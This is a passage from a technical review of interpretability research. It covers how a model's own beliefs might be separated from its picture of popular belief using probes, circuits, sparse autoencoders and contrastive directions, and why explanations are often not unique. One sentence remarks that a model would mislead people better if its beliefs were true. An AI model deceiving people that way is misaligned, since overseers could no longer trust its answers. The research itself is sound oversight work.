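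These experiments use different tests for what a model believes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to some degree to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. One can also ask whether each condition would select the model's own estimate over its representation of what people believe.

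Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. Researchers can check this only on questions with known answers, and most people get those right too. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, and list "true and believed by most Westerners" among the properties that would pass. More varied questions can still expose a poor candidate. When they added negated sentences to one set of common facts, the accuracy of some published probes fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. But a variable that tracks what most people believe would handle negation as well as one that tracks truth, since people who think Paris is in France also reject the statement that it is not.

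Coherence requires the representation to obey logic and to give the same answer when a sentence is reworded. As with contrast-consistent search, one coherent person's beliefs would pass this test, but the majority's beliefs can fail it. Suppose one person accepts two statements, a second accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. Two of the three people accept each statement, but only one accepts both, so the majority rejects the combined statement. A direction that represents majority belief could therefore break the rule for "and" on divisive topics. Researchers could look for such violations without knowing the answers, but this would not rule out a direction that represents one typical person's beliefs.

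Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. This mainly helps researchers who want to apply a probe to subjects they did not train it on. Like the earlier tests of truth directions across domains, it counts against a direction that works only for arithmetic, but it does little to distinguish what the model believes from what it takes others to believe.

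The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If researchers alter its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the claim looks false to the model, it should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper. With the right tasks, this condition can distinguish the representation of what the model believes from the representation of what it takes others to believe. Advice on whether a lamp will disturb a colony of bats should depend on the model's estimate of whether bats can see, while an answer about what most people think of bats should depend on its model of popular belief. If altering one representation changes only the first answer, and altering the other changes only the second, the researchers have good evidence of which is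 which.

This test needs both parts because a model uses both variables to predict what people write. Herrmann and Levinstein also point out that nobody has a good overall account of how a language model combines its beliefs with everything else that determines its output. A model would mislead people more effectively if its own beliefs were true, so better performance does not always mean more accurate answers.

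### One persona among others

A sceptic could reply that there is nothing for these tests to find. Sturgeon and colleagues describe a view, which they trace to Shanahan and colleagues and to a 2026 paper by Marks and colleagues, that a language model constantly selects a persona to suit the context. Training on human writing rewards a model for adopting the writer's outlook, and the helpful assistant is one more character. On the sceptical version of this view, a truth probe detects the opinions of some default character, perhaps an educated modern writer, and it is a mistake to call them the model's own.

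Herrmann and Levinstein respond to the older sceptical argument that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts sequences of words. They argue that a system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and they came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model might track the truth because this helps it predict text. The reply is sound, but it does not rule out the persona view, since tracking an educated writer's opinions would also help with prediction.

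Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and test whether it helps predict the model's responses to new prompts. They find that it does for highly capable models, and that the outputs of more capable models are generally more predictable in this way. This counts against the idea that such models produce unrelated answers, but not against the idea that they have a stable default persona, which would be just as predictable.

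The role-play experiments are more relevant because they changed the persona and checked whether the truth scores changed too. If no view had special status, playing Darwin should have changed the scores about as much as it changed the replies. Prompting and light fine-tuning hardly changed the scores. The sceptic can point out that heavier training did, and that the default persona might stay active while the model plays another. The remaining dispute is partly about words, because a variable that stays the same whatever role the model plays has much of what people mean by a model's own view, whether or not one also calls it a persona.

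For engineers, the more important question is whether this variable still matches the facts when informed people are wrong. A variable that tracked an educated writer's opinions would be very good at identifying common misconceptions but unreliable on questions educated writers have not yet worked out.

### When nobody knows the answer

Researchers can use cases of disagreement to separate the facts from Bob's mistakes, Noor's ignorance or Darwin's physics because they know the correct answers. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run their experiment on questions that human experts can't answer, because they would have no correct answers with which to measure progress.

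If a variable accurately models what the best-informed people currently believe, collecting more labels cannot show that it differs from truth. A label could show this only for a statement that those people get wrong and someone else is known to get right. But that person would then be one of the best informed.

Researchers can partly get around this by letting less informed people stand in for humanity, as in the "sandwiching" method that Mallen and colleagues adopt from earlier work. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts, who know more still, grade the result. This tests whether a method can overcome its supervisors' mistakes, but only on questions the experts can answer. Researchers can also use questions that the experts in the model's training text got wrong and that scientists settled after that text ends. Such questions are rare, and a model trained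 without the new evidence may have no better estimate than the experts had.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a very large number. Before anyone checks, a variable that tracks what people currently believe should indicate uncertainty, while a variable that tracks the facts could strongly indicate the correct answer. But a variable that tracks what people would conclude after checking would also indicate the correct answer, and it fails on questions that people cannot check.

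Researchers therefore have to use a candidate's success on the available cases as a proxy for its success on the rest. If a candidate matches the facts on all of 300 randomly drawn disagreement cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such cases is below about 1 per cent. This bound applies only to questions drawn from the same source as those 300, all of which had answers that somebody knew.

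## Several circuits for one task

Researchers can use cases of disagreement to separate what a model believes from what it thinks others believe, but only when someone knows the answer. They could instead find the circuit that produces the model's answers, see which variable it uses, and take that variable as the match for the human concept. This works only if there is just one such circuit, or if all the circuits that fit the evidence use the same variable.

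### A network with two circuits

A toy network, this reference's own, shows how the plan can fail. It computes the logic gate XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. The network has four hidden neurons:

*h₁ = a + b*, *h₂ = max(0, a + b − 0.5)*, *h₃ = max(0, a − b)* and *h₄ = max(0, b − a)*.

Its output is *(3h₁ − 4h₂) + (h₃ + h₄)*, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs | *h₁* | *h₂* | *3h₁ − 4h₂* | *h₃ + h₄* | Output |
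|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two neurons compute XOR on their own, and so do the other two. The network therefore has two circuits for one behaviour, and both are always active.

The circuit made of *h₁* and *h₂* also has two interpretations. Reading the neurons as logic gates requires choosing a cut-off for each, above which it counts as 1. With cut-offs of 0.5 and 1, *h₁* is OR and *h₂* is AND. With cut-offs of 1.5 and 0.25, *h₁* is AND and *h₂* is OR. In both interpretations the circuit computes "OR but not AND", and both fit every row of the table.

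An intervention on *h₁* can distinguish the two interpretations. When this circuit runs alone with both inputs at 0 but *h₁* set to 1 (its value when one input is 1), the result rises from 0 to 3. If *h₁* is OR, setting it to 1 switches it on, so the result should count as 1, and it does. If *h₁* is AND, 1 is still below its cut-off, so the result should have stayed at 0. The interpretation of *h₁* as OR also passes every other swap of this kind.

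### Searching every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that nearly every explanation could be checked. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible sub-network as if it were a complete network, and 85 made no errors. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

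Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. To test a candidate group, they replaced its activations with those from a run on another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Although they tried only two algorithms on this network, they found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed every test, with at least one for each algorithm. Interventions had ruled out the wrong interpretation in the toy network, but in this network they left many interpretations standing.

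No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms.

Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models use the same components for a huge number of tasks, so there is some reason to hope that they also have fewer explanations. But they have far more subsets of components that could count as circuits, and Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

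### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but after finding one they can look for another. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 on a standard task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. After a text such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", the model should prefer "Ann" to "Ben". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections.

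The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and both gave the correct answer every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

Chen and colleagues then ran 20 such searches and found only 11 connections common to all the circuits. They count this as evidence against a common core. However, 20 random sets this sparse would almost certainly have no connections in common, and the 11 connections alone were more than 90 per cent accurate. Just three of them reached 86.7 per cent. When they removed those three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent, about the same as guessing.

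Their better argument is that the model can do the task without these three connections. They split the task into its two sentence patterns, which differ in the order of the names, and found accurate circuits for each pattern that avoided all three. Removing any one of the connections from the full model left accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. This is puzzling because the three form a single path, so removing one should already break it.

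Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2, which are attention heads that stay mostly inactive on this task until someone removes the main ones. McGrath and colleagues described a similar "hydra effect", in which other parts of a model compensate for a removed part. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because those circuits are already active when the model runs normally.

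The connections may be active, but the model does not normally run with 96 per cent of its connections silenced. A search over so many subsets might find some that work only in that artificial state. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6 to 34 per cent when Chen and colleagues required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of just making the right name more likely than the wrong one. Some of the variety therefore came from a criterion that was too loose, though 34 per cent is still far below the overlap expected from a single mechanism.

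### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines groups of neurons small enough to test exhaustively in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that took two steps. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for example, a model has to get from the tower to France and then from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the country. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "France", to the correct one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

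Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the preference. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change it alone.

These alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was low, as measured by the margin between its scores for the two answers. Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger one. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory. The pattern may also arise simply because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Fewer neurons are then needed to overturn a small margin, so a group of 12 is more likely to contain two separate subsets that can each do so. The pattern therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models have more parallel mechanisms when their confidence is low.

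Another of Yavuz's experiments suggests that a model can depend on a group of neurons that doesn't represent the specific answer. In a smaller model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin on questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to reworded and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. There was therefore no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

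### Too coarse and too fine

The size of the parts also affects which circuit researchers find. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. They built circuits first from attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between rounds of attention), and then from individual neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10 per cent of parts that mattered most. The task's circuit was the set of parts selected in at least half of the examples.

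Circuits of whole components were consistent across examples. A task's circuit typically covered 88.6 per cent of the components that mattered for a single example. But removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. Most of the circuits consisted of the same MLP blocks. With circuits of neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's, but the circuit covered only 3.9 per cent of the neurons that mattered for a typical example.

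These figures come from one method of scoring the parts. A second method gave the same broad pattern but different circuits. Two component circuits for the same task, one from each method, overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Circuits from the first method for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report more agreement among the circuits behind a probed concept. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and traced which learned features contributed to a probe's score on each prompt. The circuits differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the score appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues conclude that the circuits share a core set of features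 and differ in the peripheral ones.

This doesn't conflict with the GPT-2 results, because Palit and colleagues compared different prompts under one tracing method and did not look for other circuits that produce the same score. The comparison with random features is also a weak test, since a feature that rarely appears can't predict much.

A recurring feature may not represent the concept, either. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally strong for favourable and unfavourable texts. One of the main features for truthfulness responds to place names, which is useful in a dataset where many false statements put a city in the wrong country. Choosing the features that recur most would select these along with any that track sentiment or truth.

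### When a part does more than the whole

Interventions seem to offer a way out, because they show what a network responds to. But they can also create an effect that the network does not normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction. The patch takes the activation *a_B* from one input and changes only its score along a unit vector *v*, to match the score of another activation *a_A*:

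*a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v*.

Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between inputs A and B, but no later part of the network uses it. The output equals the second number, which is 0 for both inputs. The activations are *a_A* = (1, 0) and *a_B* = (−1, 0). Patching from A into B along *v* = (1, 1)/√2 gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), so the output changes from 0 to 1. A researcher might conclude that this direction carries the difference between the inputs to the output. But copying the whole activation from A into B gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0.

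Makelov and colleagues call the second number a dormant direction. They found an example in GPT-2 on the task with the two names. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the running total that passes between layers, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses that direction. The method can therefore find a direction the model uses, but a change in output alone does not show whether it has.

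Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a reply. One of the reply's arguments, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it, is that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and control the model, which is what they want from an explanation. The toy example can also be described using the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The values along both directions differ between the inputs, and their effects on the output, +1 and −1, cancel, so neither direction is dormant. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that real networks contain such cancelling pairs in every layer where their analysis predicts an illusion. The arithmetic is the same under both descriptions, so part of the dispute is about what it means for a network to represent something.

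In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) suggest copying the whole activation at the same place and comparing its effect with the part's. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of parts at right angles add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, as (1, −1) does in the example.

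Tanyel and Ayvaz applied the check to distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it makes the output follow a chosen algorithm. On film reviews, patching the learned direction just before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of copying the whole activation, depending on the model. The usual training rewards a larger effect without limit. When they trained the method to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared. A learned direction with a very strong effect is therefore no better evidence of a match than one with a moderate effect.

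### Any algorithm in any network

A direction is a simple way to connect an algorithm to a network. Researchers can make more complicated connections by passing the activations through a reversible function, swapping part of the result and converting it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this function can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

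The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation at each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions hold at least approximately for language models. In effect, a complicated enough function can identify the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce an activation that makes the network do the same. The function then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

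Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task with two names. With flexible non-linear functions, they aligned an algorithm perfectly with language models whose parameters were still random, and less accurately with small trained models that cannot do the task. With linear functions, the fit improved roughly as the model learned the task.

The proof guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that it works on inputs that weren't used to build it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the function on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low.

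### What would single out one explanation

The usual defence against the theorem is to allow only linear connections, so that not every algorithm fits every network. This is a reasonable first choice because many concepts can be read linearly. But there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues could not give a principled argument for the restriction. Linear methods can also mislead, since the dormant direction is linear. In Othello-GPT, the restriction favoured "mine" over "black", although the two carry the same information once the turn is known.

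Testing on new inputs is easier to justify, because an explanation of how a model uses names should work for names the researchers did not train on. This test rules out functions that memorise their training examples, but it does not distinguish between two circuits that both compute XOR.

Choosing the smallest circuit is harder to justify. Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should disqualify a completely different explanation, and in their networks, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. There is also no obvious reason why a trained network would use the smallest circuit that could do the task.

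A stricter requirement is faithfulness, which means that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and the parts left out make little difference. Matching the full range of the model's outputs is a strong version of the first condition, and it made the circuits in GPT-2 more similar. The second condition would reject both circuits in the toy XOR network, because leaving out either pair of neurons halves the output from 2 to 1. Only the whole network would pass, which is the right result if the aim is to describe everything the network does, but less useful if the aim is to find a small mechanism to inspect. None of these requirements has been enough to produce a unique explanation.

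### Redundancy and difference in content

How much this matters depends on what the circuits share. If they hold copies of the same variable, it is easy to read but hard to edit. In the toy network, removing *h₁* and *h₂* leaves every answer correct, and so does removing *h₃* and *h₄*. An engineer who tested each pair separately might conclude that neither pair matters. Backup heads make the problem worse because they may show little activity until after the edit.

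A successful edit does not show where the network stored the information. Makelov and colleagues found that some edits can change a fact in a language model by activating a dormant direction, whether or not the edited weights stored that fact. This may explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

Two circuits can also compute different concepts that agree on all the usual inputs. In the toy network, one circuit in effect checks whether the inputs add up to 1, and the other checks whether they differ. These checks agree whenever the inputs are 0 or 1, but if *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the first pair of neurons gives 1 and the second gives 0. The two circuits in GPT-2 could be related in the same way, since Chen and colleagues compared their connections and their accuracy on the task, but not their answers to unusual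 sentences.

Researchers cannot use faithfulness alone to distinguish a model's variable for truth from its variable for popular belief, because faithfulness is measured against the model's own output. Suppose a model represents the fact that bats can see, but completes a sentence in a horror story by saying they are blind. A faithful circuit for that sentence would run through the variable for popular belief. To find the variable for the fact, researchers would need a task in which the model relies on it, such as the earlier example of advice about a bat colony.

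## Different feature dictionaries from the same network

Researchers can look for a concept in a network without starting from a task, as a circuit search does, or from labels, as a probe does. They can break the network's activations into a long list of features and then look for one that seems to match a word. But the same network can be broken into more than one such list, which makes this a less good place to start.

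### From activations to a dictionary

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation *a* into a list of feature strengths,

*f(a) = σ(W_e a + b_e)*,

where *σ* sets most of the strengths to zero and keeps the rest positive. Its decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its strength and adds up the results:

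*â = W_d f(a) + b_d*.

The columns of *W_d* are the directions. Training minimises

*‖a − â‖² + λS(f(a))*,

where the first term is the reconstruction error, *S* is a penalty on active features (often the sum of their strengths), and *λ* sets its weight. A common variant, TopK, has no such penalty and simply keeps the *k* largest strengths.

The objective contains no human labels, so people have to name the features afterwards. They read the texts on which a feature is most active, or ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. To find a feature for a particular word, they can label texts and pick the feature whose activation correlates best with the labels.

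Many researchers hoped that these dictionaries would converge on a unique and complete set of features, none of which would break down into simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such features canonical units.

### The same data with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders trained on the same network learn the same features. They trained the autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters.

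The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder's directions and once for the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. At least some of the unshared features were meaningful. One training run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

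More runs recover some of the missing features, but slowly. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42 per cent chance of appearing in another run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. Some features therefore appear in nearly every run, while others rarely appear.

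The 30 per cent overlap depends on how researchers train the autoencoder as well as on Llama itself. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the strengths were more stable than the TopK kind. Earlier studies of that older type, with smaller dictionaries for GPT-2, had found more than 90 per cent of features shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different dictionaries.

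### One feature for squares, or three

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the features too. Leask and colleagues recount an example from Bricken and colleagues, who found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

To study such changes, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A drop in error meant the smaller dictionary had been missing that information, while a rise meant the new feature duplicated something already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest.

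Other features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues therefore trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 features in one dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The decomposition is approximate, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions.

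An example with coloured shapes explains why features combine. Suppose each picture shows a red, green or blue circle, square or triangle. A dictionary of six features can have one for each shape and one for each colour, while a dictionary of nine can have one for each combination. Suppose also that "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and that the activation for a blue square is their sum. The small dictionary needs two features, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. The large one needs a single feature, halfway between the two directions, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

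Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the large one has the lower penalty. Training can therefore produce a "blue square" feature even if the network represents colour and shape separately. "Square" is then one feature in the small dictionary and three in the large one. If all nine combinations are equally common, the "blue square" feature correctly classifies seven of the nine as square or not square, but it is just as accurate for "blue".

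The same thing can happen with truth. Suppose the network adds one direction to the activation when a statement is true and a second, perpendicular direction when people believe it. Of 1,000 statements, 490 are true and believed, 490 are neither, 10 are true but not believed, and 10 are believed but not true.

| Features in the dictionary | Total strength over 1,000 statements |
|---|---|
| "True"; "believed" | 490 × 2 + 20 = 1,000 |
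| "True and believed"; "true but not believed"; "believed but not true" | 490 × 1.41 + 20 ≈ 713 |

Both dictionaries again reconstruct every activation, and the second has the lower penalty. Its main feature, "true and believed", agrees with the facts on 990 statements and with common belief on 990. A researcher who picked it as the best match for truth would have a feature that matches belief equally well, although the network represents the two separately.

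### Transformations that leave the fit unchanged

Identifiability theory gives a formal account of when data determine a set of features. Let *c* be the list of feature strengths and *G* the matrix of directions, so that *a = Gc*. For any invertible matrix *T*,

*a = (GT⁻¹)(Tc)*.

The directions *GT⁻¹* with the strengths *Tc* therefore fit every activation exactly as well as the originals. Without further assumptions, any such *T* is allowed, so we cannot use the data to choose one set of features over another. A model is identifiable if the only transformations left are harmless, such as reordering the features.

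Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, prove a general theorem for working out which transformations of the concepts remain possible under a given model. Each model makes assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and how they produce activations. A transformation remains possible only if both sets of assumptions still hold after it is applied, so each added assumption can rule out more transformations.

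| Assumptions | Transformations that remain |
|---|---|
| Activations are a linear, one-to-one function of the concepts | Any invertible linear transformation |
| The same, and the concepts are independent with equal variance | Rotations and reflections |
| The same, and at most one concept has a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution | Reordering and changes of sign |
| Linear, at most *s* concepts are active at once, and any 2*s* directions are linearly independent | Reordering and rescaling |

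The Gaussian case is a problem because a cloud of points from two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance looks the same after any rotation. Nothing in the data then marks the original axes. (The theorem as Squires and Ravikumar state it leaves only reordering, but changing a concept's sign also preserves the assumptions.)

The last row is closest to a sparse autoencoder. If two different combinations of at most *s* features produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*s* directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce this condition, so they lack the guarantee. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the condition after training, but an exact check is impractical for a large dictionary, so researchers would have to rely on bounds.

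Combined features can break the condition. If a dictionary has directions for "blue", "square" and "blue square", and the third lies exactly along the sum of the first two, the three directions are linearly dependent. The guarantee then covers only inputs with one active feature, but the GPT-2 dictionaries had between 35 and 44 active features on average.

The guarantee also requires every combination of up to *s* concepts to occur in the data, and it applies to one choice of *s* and one dictionary size. Suppose we allow only one active feature per statement in the example above. The activations lie along three directions, so the only three-feature solution, apart from order and scale, is the dictionary with "true and believed", which has no single feature for truth.

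Even when a dictionary is identifiable, meaning that only one would be best, the random seed can still affect which dictionary training finds. Identifiability theory describes models that fit the distribution of activations perfectly, but real training can stop at different local optima.

### Concepts that occur together

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested these methods on generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject, so the right answers were known. They could control how often two properties occurred together, such as a positive tone and a scientific subject. For each concept, they picked the feature that correlated best with the labels.

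Probes trained on the labels identified the concepts better than sparse autoencoders did until the correlation between the two properties reached 0.9, although the probes' results began to worsen above 0.5. One variant of the sparse autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, gave steady results throughout.

These figures are discouraging for anyone looking for a feature that represents truth. In the example with 1,000 statements, truth and belief have a correlation of 0.96. A method that separates tone from subject in ordinary text may not separate two concepts that coincide this often.

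Most of the features in the experiment responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then steered the models with the single best feature for each concept and used probes on the final layer to measure what changed. The intended concept moved in the right direction, but other concepts moved too. On average, the effect on the intended concept was between 0.25 and 0.84 times the combined effect on the others, depending on the model and the autoencoder.

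That ratio makes each side effect look larger than it is, because it adds up the changes in every value of the other three concepts. The steering was also strong, at five times the feature's highest normal strength. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that a feature chosen by correlation controls the concept it detects.

### Directions that hardly change

Directions built from labelled contrasts are much easier to reproduce. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had two language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as intellectual honesty and overclaiming. Each story for one side was matched with a story for the other side that started from the same situation. The direction for each pair of opposites is the difference between the average activations for the 1,000 stories on one side and the 1,000 on the other.

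They then split the stories in half and calculated each direction separately from each half. In three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the median cosine between the two versions was 0.994 to 0.995. The directions also picked out examples of every concept in real conversations or web pages, as judged by another language model. Steering with them generally moved the models' answers towards the intended concept.

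Averaging explains much of the stability. An average has no local optima, so only the choice of stories differs between the halves. If the story pairs vary randomly around a fixed difference, the expected cosine between two directions, each calculated from *N* pairs, is approximately

*N / (N + r)*,

where *r* compares the random variation with the size of the fixed difference. With *r* = 2.8, the formula gives 0.994 for halves of 500. It gives 0.989 for quarters of 250, and Scherbakov and colleagues measured 0.988 to 0.990. The formula approaches 1 for any difference that is consistent across the stories, whether or not it is the difference that the researchers wanted.

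The directions changed more when something other than the sample changed. Two sets of 500 stories by different language models gave directions with a median cosine of about 0.87, though each direction still classified the other model's stories almost perfectly. The direction also depends on which opposite is chosen. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that a direction for calm would mostly separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones if it were measured against the average of many other emotions, but is more specific when measured against anxiety. "Truthfulness vs lying" was among the slowest 5 per cent of pairs to reach a stable direction in all three models. Pairs whose two sets of stories used similar words tended to be slow.

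A direction can also be stable and wrong. In the example with 1,000 statements, let the first entry of the activation be 1 if a statement is true and 0 otherwise, and let the second be 1 if people believe it and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the average activation for statements people labelled false from the average for those they labelled true gives the direction (0.96, 1). The same calculation with corrected labels gives (1, 0.96). With the cut-off at 0.98, halfway between the two groups' average scores, the first direction repeats all 20 of the labellers' mistakes, while the second classifies every statement correctly.

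But the cosine between the two directions is 0.999, higher than the agreement between halves in the story experiment. The halves would agree closely whichever labels the researchers used, because both would contain the same systematic mistakes. A split-half test measures how much a method depends on the sample, so it doesn't detect these mistakes.

### An unstable tool or several variables

Two autoencoder runs on the same network and activations can produce different dictionaries even if the network has only one variable for a concept. Seed dependence is therefore primarily evidence about the autoencoder. The nearly separate circuits in GPT-2, by contrast, were different sets of the network's own connections. Seed dependence also provides little evidence about whether separately trained networks converge.

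Some of the instability may still come from the network itself. If the network represents more features than a dictionary can hold, each run has to leave some out, and the features that appear only in larger dictionaries suggest this happens. But Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. If every run simply drew at random from one fixed list, they would overlap more, because each would cover more of the list.

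A tool can give stable results that still combine several variables. Subtracting averages always produces one direction per contrast, and in the example with 1,000 statements that direction is a nearly equal mixture of truth and belief. A sparse autoencoder could likewise find a "true and believed" feature with every seed. If some runs missed the rarer "true but not believed" feature, keeping only the features found in every run would preserve the first and discard the second, even though the second is the one that shows the difference between truth and belief.

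Researchers can test whether a network holds several variables for one concept. They take two features from any of the network's dictionaries, compare them on cases where they disagree, and then change each in turn, as in the earlier example of advice about a bat colony. If the two changes affect different kinds of answer, the network probably holds two variables, even if each feature appeared in only one training run.
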